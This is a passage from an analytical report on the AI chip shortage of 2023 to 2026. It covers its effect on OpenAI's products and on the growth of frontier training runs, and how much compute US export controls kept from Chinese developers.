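### Equity, exclusivity and other companies' chips

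AI companies that couldn't get enough chips with cash could also offer cloud companies equity or a commitment to use their services and chips. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and remained its exclusive cloud provider, a role it had held since 2019. That September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator. Anthropic also took money from Google and used its TPUs. Pascal relays an anonymous hint of smaller deals, in which a large cloud company offered a start-up unusually good prices in return for equity.

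The companies announced the large deals publicly, but it's less clear how far the shortage caused them. A company that plans to train ever larger models needs billions of dollars even when chips are plentiful, and a cloud company that invests in it gets much of the money back as rent for computing. Still, a promise of computing capacity was worth more in 2023 than in an ordinary year. Altman was telling people that he couldn't get enough GPUs, and a rival to OpenAI without a large cloud company behind it would have had to wait for them like everyone else.

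OpenAI's exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft made it dependent on how fast Microsoft could build and equip data centres. By June 2024 that wasn't fast enough, so the two companies agreed with Oracle that OpenAI could use Oracle's cloud as well.

Switching to TPUs or Trainium also did less to relieve the shortage than it might seem. According to Shilov, TSMC made both chips, and the cloud companies' accelerators use high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, as Nvidia's do. A developer that moved from H100s to TPUs was therefore still using chips from the same packaging lines. It gained access to Google's place in the queue, but the move added nothing to the world's supply unless the developer used older TPUs that would otherwise have sat idle.

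AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, sold comparable chips for 60 to 70 percent of what Nvidia charged, according to TrendForce. Pascal's contacts disagreed about why so few developers bought them. A cloud executive thought that getting everything to work on AMD's chips might take two months, long enough for a competitor to launch first. An engineer thought two months was far too high an estimate and pointed to published tests on AMD's MI250. The retired industry professional doubted that many were available, because AMD hadn't made many and Nvidia was taking up TSMC's packaging lines.

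Cloud companies kept moving to chips of their own design after the shortage ended. In 2026 TrendForce forecast that servers built around these chips would make up 27.8 percent of that year's AI server shipments, and nearly 40 percent by 2030. The shortage may have sped up this move, but Google had been making TPUs since 2015, and any company that spends billions of dollars a year with Nvidia has reason to want an alternative.

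### Products that came late

There is good first-hand evidence that OpenAI was short of chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023, "We're so short on GPUs the less people use our products the better." He was half joking, and the remark flattered OpenAI by implying that its products were in high demand. But that year OpenAI did cap how many messages subscribers could send to GPT-4, and in November it stopped accepting new subscribers for about a month because demand had exceeded its capacity.

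The evidence for which products OpenAI postponed is weaker. Altman met a group of developers in Britain in May 2023, and Humanloop, which made developer tools, published an account of what he said. According to Humanloop, OpenAI was "extremely GPU-limited", and this was delaying many of its short-term plans. Pascal names four of them: fine-tuning, dedicated capacity for individual customers, a longer context window and multimodal features. Pascal and Parekh both rely on Humanloop's second-hand account, so their posts don't corroborate each other.

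OpenAI's later releases provide a check on it.

| Feature | Where it stood in May 2023 | When OpenAI released it |
|---|---|---|
| Image input for GPT-4 | OpenAI had demonstrated it in March | From September 2023 in ChatGPT, and November for developers |
| Longer context (how much text the model can take in at once) | About 6,000 words for most GPT-4 users, and 25,000 for a few | November 2023, nearly 100,000 words |
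| Fine-tuning (extra training on a customer's own data) | Only for older GPT-3 models | August 2023 for GPT-3.5 |

Customers got these features three to six months after the meeting. Parekh relayed a warning that multimodal features might not arrive until 2024, but they came somewhat sooner. Half a year is a long delay for a young company in a competitive market, though short by the standards of AI research, and it isn't clear that chips caused all of it.

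Image input is the best example of a product that came out late even though the research behind it wasn't late. GPT-4 could already interpret pictures in March 2023, when OpenAI showed it turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. Offering this to millions of people would have taken many more GPUs, which supports Humanloop's account. But OpenAI also spent the months before release testing whether the feature would identify strangers in photographs or give bad medical advice, and it would have needed to do that even with more chips.

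Longer context required more chips for a different reason. The more text a model takes in, the more GPU memory each conversation occupies, so each chip can serve fewer people. Yet Anthropic offered a context window of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, in the same month that Altman explained why OpenAI's longer context would have to wait. Anthropic almost certainly had fewer chips than OpenAI, but it also had far fewer customers. A company with a popular product can have fewer chips per customer than a smaller rival, and this gave Anthropic an opening.

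The evidence about Microsoft is less clear. An anonymous source told Pascal that the company was limiting its employees' access to GPUs, and compared their queues to those for a university mainframe in the 1970s. The source guessed that OpenAI was using up the supply. Microsoft didn't confirm this, but in its annual report that July it added GPUs to the list of things its data centres depended on and might not be able to get. The report is first-hand evidence that Microsoft saw a risk of shortage, though only the anonymous source describes the rationing.

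### Research that came late

OpenAI had to divide its chips between serving customers and doing research. Pascal cites a May 2023 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI was short of capacity for both, but that if he had to pick, he would choose more capacity for serving customers (inference).

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, wrote in 2023 that the shortage was limiting product launches and model training in ways outsiders couldn't see. He sat on OpenAI's board, so he was better placed than most to know, but he gave no examples.

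The clearest example came from inside OpenAI a year later. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His first-hand account describes a real loss to research, but it is also a complaint about priorities. OpenAI had many more chips by 2024 than when it made the promise, and its managers decided which teams got them.

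A shortage of chips for a safety team may not delay the next model at all, because the chips the team didn't get can go into training. This makes it hard to estimate from a company's internal shortages how long its best model was delayed. The same applies to the queues at Microsoft, which, if the anonymous source was right, slowed Microsoft's researchers but saved time for OpenAI's.

Smaller developers were less able to reassign chips from one project to another. A start-up that planned to train its first model on a new cluster could do little until the cluster arrived, so a wait of several months delayed both its research and its product. Most of these companies weren't at the frontier, and the world's best model would probably have been just as good without them. But without the shortage, some might have caught up sooner, and a few might have found better methods.

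The shortage may also have influenced how ambitious the leading companies were. In April 2023, Altman said at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that progress would come in other ways. VentureBeat connected this to the cost and scarcity of GPUs, though it noted that Altman hadn't mentioned them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, disagreed. He thought developers had learned over the previous year that their models were larger than they needed to be.

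Gomez's explanation fits the research of the time. DeepMind showed in 2022 that many language models had too many parameters for the amount of text in their training data, and that a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same FLOP. A developer could therefore stop building bigger models and still want a bigger training run. Altman was talking about the number of parameters, so OpenAI may still have wanted to use more FLOP in 2023.

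## Did the largest training runs grow more slowly?

Judging by the public record, the largest training runs did grow more slowly, but only a little. The compute of the largest known run grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and about 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the earlier pace had continued, a run of Grok 4's size would have arrived less than three months sooner. The estimates behind these rates are so rough that there may have been no slowdown, or a much longer delay, and a chip shortage is only one possible cause of a slowdown.

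### The trend since 2010

Epoch AI measures growth by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. Compute that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this plot, and the slope gives the factor. For notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, the factor is 4.1 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations or it set a record on a recognised test.

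That average includes many small models. Among models that ranked in the ten largest when they came out, growth was faster, at 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but it slowed to about 4.2-fold around 2018, before any of the three shortages began. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers had far more hardware available than their experiments used, so they could scale up training runs quickly by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

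Training runs for language models started small and caught up with the largest runs for other kinds of model around mid-2020. From then until May 2024, the ten largest language model runs grew about fivefold a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI has since narrowed the interval to 4–6, and its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold as the rate since 2020.

A simple test of whether the largest runs fell behind is to extend the growth trend forward from GPT-3. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run in March 2023 should have been about 10²⁵ FLOP, and at fivefold about 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, falls between the two. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released that December with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also falls between the predictions for its date. The largest runs were therefore roughly on trend at the end of 2023, which fits the other evidence that the pandemic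 shortage had little effect on them.

Fitting a line to the shortage years alone doesn't help much. For models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimates 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is too wide to rule out a large slowdown or speedup.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI found that in the largest runs since 2018, the number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in computing power, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have run their chips closer to peak speed, adding perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but figures exist for only 22 models.

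Epoch AI separately estimates that training runs for the largest language models since 2020 have grown 1.4 times longer each year, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If training compute grew fivefold a year, longer runs account for closer to a fifth of that growth than a third.

A developer with too few chips can train for longer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. With the same chips, it could have done a run almost three times as large in nine months. A run ten times as large, the size of its later model GPT-4.5, would have taken more than two and a half years. Longer runs can therefore make up for a moderate shortage, but a developer that wants ten times the compute needs a bigger cluster.

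There is also a point beyond which a longer run is a waste. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting *T* years before that date gives it *T* years of computing, but with chips and methods that are *T* years old by the end. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can do by 3 a year, and better chips by 1.35, or about 4.05 together. What the developer gets out of the run is then proportional to:

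*T* / 4.05^*T*

This is largest when *T* = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Allowing for uncertainty in those rates, Epoch AI puts the limit between 6 and 14 months. GPT-4's run was much shorter than that, so developers who ran out of chips in 2023 could still have trained for longer. Epoch AI fitted one steady rate to the whole period, so its figure doesn't show whether they lengthened their runs faster when chips were short.

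### How much of the world's stock a run takes

If training compute grew fivefold a year while runs got 1.4 times longer each year, the combined speed of the chips working on the largest run grew about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4). Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed of all Nvidia's AI chips in use has grown only about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The largest run's share of that stock would then have grown about 1.55-fold a year, doubling about every 19 months.

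The 10,000-GPU cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 held about 1.5 percent of the world's Nvidia computing power at the time, if all its GPUs were V100s. The 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 also held about 1.5 percent in mid-2022. But GPT-3 needed very little of the 2020 cluster's time, while GPT-4 took up its whole cluster for three months. Training GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as training GPT-3. The faster cluster accounts for a factor of about 6, and using far more of the cluster's capacity accounts for the remaining factor of 11.

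OpenAI could only do that once, because after GPT-4 it had no idle capacity of that kind left to fill. A much larger run required a much larger cluster. The next big step came from xAI, which opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 3 percent of the installed Nvidia stock. The world had plenty of chips for a run ten times the size of GPT-4, but it was hard to get enough of them to one developer in one place.

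Nvidia's chips are only part of the stock. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei make accelerators too. Counting all the major designers, Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with Nvidia supplying just over 60 percent of it. Measured against that broader and more recent figure, the largest run's share would hardly have risen. The Nvidia estimate is also indirect, because Epoch AI derived it from Nvidia's revenue, assumed prices and a database that probably covers about a fifth of the chips.

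Its quarterly figures suggest that installed Nvidia computing power grew about 2.5-fold in 2020, 2.4-fold in 2021 and 2.6-fold in 2022. It grew only 1.7-fold in 2023, then 2.7-fold in 2024.

The low figure for 2023 probably reflects sales from before the shortage as much as the shortage itself. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters use three months after it is sold, so about half of the year's new chips were sold before the boom reached Nvidia's revenue. The figure may also be too low. Epoch AI's newer sales data imply that Nvidia sold roughly four times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2022, which would mean the installed stock a little more than doubled. On either set of figures, the stock grew no faster in the first year of the boom than it had when few companies were training large language models.

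### The two years after GPT-4

Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, and no known run used more for over a year. Then, in February 2025, two much larger models came out within ten days of each other. xAI's Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶, used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶.

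Grok 4 came out 27.8 months after GPT-4 and used 24 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes 23.6 months to grow 24-fold, so by this measure Grok 4 was 4.2 months late. The table shows the same calculation for other models, also starting from GPT-4. It includes results for fivefold and fourfold growth, the two ends of the range that Epoch AI recommends.

| End point | Released | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Against fivefold growth | Against fourfold growth |
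|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google | December 2023 | 2.4 times | 2 months late | 1 month late |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 17 times | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | February 2025 | 10 times | 6 months late | 4 months late |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 24 times | 4 months late | On time |

The answer depends heavily on the date of measurement. On 31 December 2024, the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the record was 15 months behind a trend of fivefold growth per year. Seven weeks later, the release of Grok 3 cut the gap to two months. Because the record rises in jumps, the measured slowdown is much larger just before a jump than just after one.

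Using release dates may also understate the delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it for about seven months. If xAI released Grok 4 soon after finishing it, measuring between the ends of the two training runs would make the delay ten or eleven months instead of four.

An error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute could change the result almost as much. If GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the delay to Grok 4 grows by five months, and if it used half as much, Grok 4 came out a month early. The next large runs came somewhere between on time and a year late, and the data don't support a more precise estimate.

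### Why the next tenfold step took two years

If there was a delay of a few months, a shortage of chips could have caused it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Training GPT-4.5 in 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed would have required about 78,000 H100s, more than three-quarters of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023 but only a fifth of its stock at the end of 2024.

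If training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, a model ten times the size of GPT-4 would have been due in August 2024. OpenAI would have had to train it that spring, probably using about half of its chips for three months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, as saying it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its GPUs for three months on a single, even larger run in 2025. In 2024, too, it was much more sensible to wait half a year for the stock of chips to double, and GPT-4.5 came out about half a year later than the trend implied.

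Developers also need data centres to house their chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies take about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the first data centres from the investment boom were completed in August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that this affected GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5* quotes him as saying that the compute OpenAI needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to spread the run over several.

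But construction didn't have to take two years. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, says it built Colossus in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power. A developer that cared enough about having one big cluster could build one quickly if it could get the chips.

A company has to wait for chips to be delivered and then installed. A laboratory that ordered H100s in April 2023 and waited 11 months, the longest lead time of that year, would have received them in March 2024. CoreWeave, the GPU cloud company, has reported taking about three months to install new hardware. Training could start in June and finish in September, and the model would probably be ready for the public around the end of the year. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 appeared shortly afterwards. If the wait for chips had been four months, as it was by early 2024, the laboratory would have finished seven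 months sooner. Seven months is an upper limit on the delay, because large customers with standing orders probably waited less.

Many developers also had to share the chips. In 2024, nine companies (Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) released ten models that each used, by Epoch AI's estimates, between three-quarters and twice GPT-4's compute. Together these ten runs used about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than GPT-4.5 used. So the industry had enough compute for a run ten times the size of GPT-4, but used it to train ten models of about GPT-4's size. This fits the way Nvidia divided its H100s among many buyers.

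The effects of power shortages are hard to separate from those of chip shortages. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 78,000 of them need around 110 megawatts. OpenAI's data centres together had about 200 megawatts at the end of 2023. A run of GPT-4.5's size would therefore have taken more than half of OpenAI's power as well as most of its chips. The turbines in Memphis suggest that local grids delayed some projects, but nobody has measured by how much.

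A lack of training data is a weaker explanation for this period. Both xAI and OpenAI later found or generated enough data for runs 10 to 24 times the size of GPT-4's, and the supply of human writing can't have grown much in between. Larger runs generally need more text, though, and Epoch AI mentions good data as a possible limit on future ones.

Larger training runs still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models, which may have made them less interested in larger runs. Transformer describes headlines in autumn 2024 announcing that scaling was dead, and the disappointment that greeted GPT-4.5 a few months later. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested whether the returns to scale had become poor, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and used similar methods, so comparing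 them isolates the effect of extra compute. Extrapolating from them, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as its size predicted, or better.

Apart from the chip shortage, the main reason was heavier post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. According to Epoch AI, from about September 2024 new methods let developers use roughly a tenth of the computing power in the first stage and still get the same performance. That helps to explain why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5. It explains much less about why no company had trained a model ten times the size of GPT-4 by the summer of 2024, before the methods were widely known. The methods also appealed to developers partly because chips were short, since a company with plenty of chips could have used them on a larger model.

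Cheaper methods become a more plausible explanation over time. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that rate, it could have done a run about two and a half times the size of Grok 4's in three months. Yet in 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

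ChatGPT's users also took up chips that OpenAI might have used for training. By Epoch AI's spending figures for 2024, inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute budget, while Transformer cites an estimate of 44 percent. OpenAI spent several times as much on inference as on the final training runs of its released models. But its own researchers used the largest share, according to Epoch AI. Companies test new methods in many smaller runs before they risk months of computing on a big one, so cutting these experiments could have produced a larger model that was no better.

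### What a trend line can't show

All of these delays are measured from a trend line that Epoch AI fitted partly to the shortage years. If scarcity held down growth from 2020 to 2024, the line is too low and the delays are understated. The trend's growth rate is also uncertain. Grok 4 came out six months early measured against the bottom of Epoch AI's original interval, 3.1-fold growth a year, and nine months late against the top, 7.3-fold.

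Without a chip shortage, the largest training runs might well have jumped above the old trend, because after ChatGPT investors were willing to pay for much larger runs than before. Even with TSMC's packaging lines full, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI had historically made each generation of GPT about a hundred times larger than the last. Doing that every two years would mean tenfold growth a year, and against that pace Grok 4 was 11 months late. Such growth is unrealistic in You's view, but a boom in spending and a shortage of chips could still have offset each other, leaving the trend looking unchanged.

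After GPT-4, the largest training run also no longer reliably produced the best model. According to Epoch AI, most leading models over the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's compute, yet they improved a great deal. Transformer reports that Grok 4, despite its greater compute, wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A four-month delay in the largest runs therefore wouldn't necessarily have set the best models back by four months.

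## How much computing power did US export controls keep from Chinese labs?

US export controls kept very little computing power from Chinese developers in the first year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in October 2023. After that, the best chip Nvidia could freely sell in China had about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed. Chinese companies made up part of the loss with smuggled chips, Huawei's accelerators and computers rented abroad, but estimates of how much vary widely.

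### Slower links, then slower chips

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS scored computing speed by multiplying a chip's peak, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. The limit for links was 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 reached both, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

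Nvidia left the speed alone and slowed the links, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | Freely until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | Never freely |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
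| H20 | 148 | 900 | Early 2024 to April 2025, then with a licence |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | With a licence since January 2026 |

When many chips train one model, each works on part of it and they constantly exchange results. The restricted links join the eight chips inside a server. Suppose a job on H100s takes 90 hours of calculation and 10 hours of waiting for those links. On H800s the waiting grows to 22.5 hours, so the job takes 112.5 hours instead of 100. Engineers can reduce the waiting by having chips calculate while data is on its way. The speed that Denain and Wu assume for the H800 implies a larger loss, of more than a third compared with a typical large run.

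In October 2023 BIS stopped using the speed of connections between chips as a test for restricting exports. Any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for a second tier of restrictions.

The H20 is a poor chip for training. A 90-day run the size of GPT-4's would take about 7,800 H100s or 52,000 H20s, if both ran at 35 percent of peak speed. At roughly $12,500 for an H20 and $30,000 for an H100, the H20s would cost $650 million instead of $230 million, and the developer would have to keep almost seven times as many chips working together.

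The H20 is much better for inference than its computing speed suggests. A model that generates an answer word by word spends much of its time reading from memory, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. A Chinese company could therefore serve its users with H20s and keep its H800s for training.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which modern accelerators need. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory already attached, so the rule mainly hurt Chinese companies making their own accelerators.

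### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold almost none in the quarter ending in October.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the H100's processor and faster memory. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, include independent laboratory testing of every shipment and checks on who uses the chips remotely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, add that sales must not delay American orders and that shipments to China cannot exceed half of those to American users. They cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s on these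 terms.

Chinese companies got far fewer H200s. In July 2026 the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. So in December 2026 a Chinese company can legally buy an H200 with a licence,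 but Nvidia isn't shipping any.

About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because China was withholding approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That count is much higher than Nvidia's sales suggest, since $2.4 billion buys roughly 100,000 chips at about $25,000 each. Either the count is too high or Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of those chips as sold.

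Tang and Tran think China lets in enough foreign chips to ease its worst bottlenecks while it pushes companies towards domestic ones. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, had expected China to take whatever chips it could get. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win better chips. Beijing then won access to a chip more than six times as fast and still limited imports. It may now be holding out for something better again, but Tang and Tran's view is a simpler explanation of these events.

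### What Chinese companies bought legally

Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s worth $1 billion for delivery that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from delivering many of the 2024 orders. In November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its main model.

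A stockpile like this quickly falls behind. If two companies started with equal computing power, and one stopped buying chips while the other kept pace with the world's capacity, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, the first would have 30 percent of the second's computing power after one year and 9 percent after two.

The October 2022 and October 2023 rules had very different effects on Nvidia's sales. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said in November 2023 that China and other restricted countries had brought in 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue in recent quarters, which was no less than before the controls. Three months later she said China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage.

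Sales recovered in 2024, when Nvidia began shipping the H20 in volume. SemiAnalysis forecast that summer that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s, worth about $12 billion. A million H20s have the same combined peak speed as 150,000 H100s, so most researchers would count them as 150,000 "H100-equivalents".

If Chinese companies had spent the same money on H100s at $30,000 each, they would have bought about 400,000, so by this estimate the rules kept 250,000 H100-equivalents from them in 2024. But Chinese spending would probably have grown without the rules, as American spending did. If China had kept its 20 to 25 percent share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would have bought the equivalent of 770,000 to 970,000 H100s that year, which puts the shortfall at 600,000 to 800,000. That shortfall is one and a half to two times OpenAI's stock at the end of the year.

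Each H20 uses roughly as much of TSMC's packaging capacity as an H100, and more high-bandwidth memory. While packaging was the bottleneck, every H20 that Nvidia made for China probably meant close to one fewer H100 for buyers elsewhere. The 2026 licence terms address this problem by banning delays to American orders.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from court cases, resellers' offers and gaps in trade statistics, because smugglers leave no sales records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

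Epoch AI has one piece of independent evidence, from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $46,000 per H100 in a complete server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 70,000 H100s, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and Malaysia is only one possible route, so the gap neither confirms the median nor counts much against it.

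### Huawei's chips, many of them from Taiwan

Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. US rules bar TSMC from making them, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC can't buy the most advanced tools, and McGuire believes the company is stuck at 7 nanometres, the process TSMC used for the A100 in 2020.

Huawei got around this for a while. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip made by TSMC turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei used shell companies to get more than two million processor dies (single pieces of silicon before packaging) from TSMC. McGuire puts the number at nearly three million, made in 2023 and 2024.

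Huawei's best accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so two to three million TSMC dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, which makes those dies potentially equivalent to 600,000 to 900,000 H100s. That is about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips provide in Epoch AI's median estimate.

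A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited how many accelerators Huawei could make. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei might produce 1.5 million dies in 2025 but have only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators. The Commerce Department estimated 200,000 accelerators, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. At 60 percent of an H100 each, these estimates equal 120,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. The December 2024 memory rule therefore seems to have had a large effect, although Chinese companies had stockpiled memory beforehand.

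McGuire calculates that Huawei produced less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. The figure would be about 5 percent if Huawei made 800,000 accelerators, twice the highest public estimate. He expects the percentage to keep falling. Under Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips would have lower peak speeds than the 910C.

### Rented chips abroad

US controls applied to chips that Chinese companies bought for their own data centres abroad, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But Chinese companies could rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers, which Tang and Tran call the path of least resistance around the rules.

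Estimates of rented capacity are too wide to be very informative. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the 16 million that large American cloud providers hold, subtracts what American AI laboratories rent, and estimates how much of the rest Chinese companies might be using.

The top of that range looks much too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. One adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and gets about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from the work that Chinese AI companies do and gets 2.8 million. The second estimate involves a lot of guessing, as its author admits, but China can hardly be renting 9 million H100-equivalents if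 it needs fewer than 3 million in total.

BIS restricted rentals in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of computing power, by the same speed score as before. That is about 760 H100s, which could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed, a tenth the size of GPT-4's. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

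The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary considers these countries unusually likely places for chips to be diverted. All of this came too late to affect any model trained between 2022 and 2024.

### China's share of the world's capacity

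*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 large AI computing systems built since 2019. By March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China 15 percent. The data covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and a Chinese company with smuggled chips has little reason to announce them. Pilz and colleagues believe the national shares are still broadly right. But if they found Chinese systems only half as often as other countries' systems, China's true share would be about 26 percent. They also count systems by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents doesn't count as Chinese.

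An estimate based on chip sales is similar. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The world had more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so China's share was about 13 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million.

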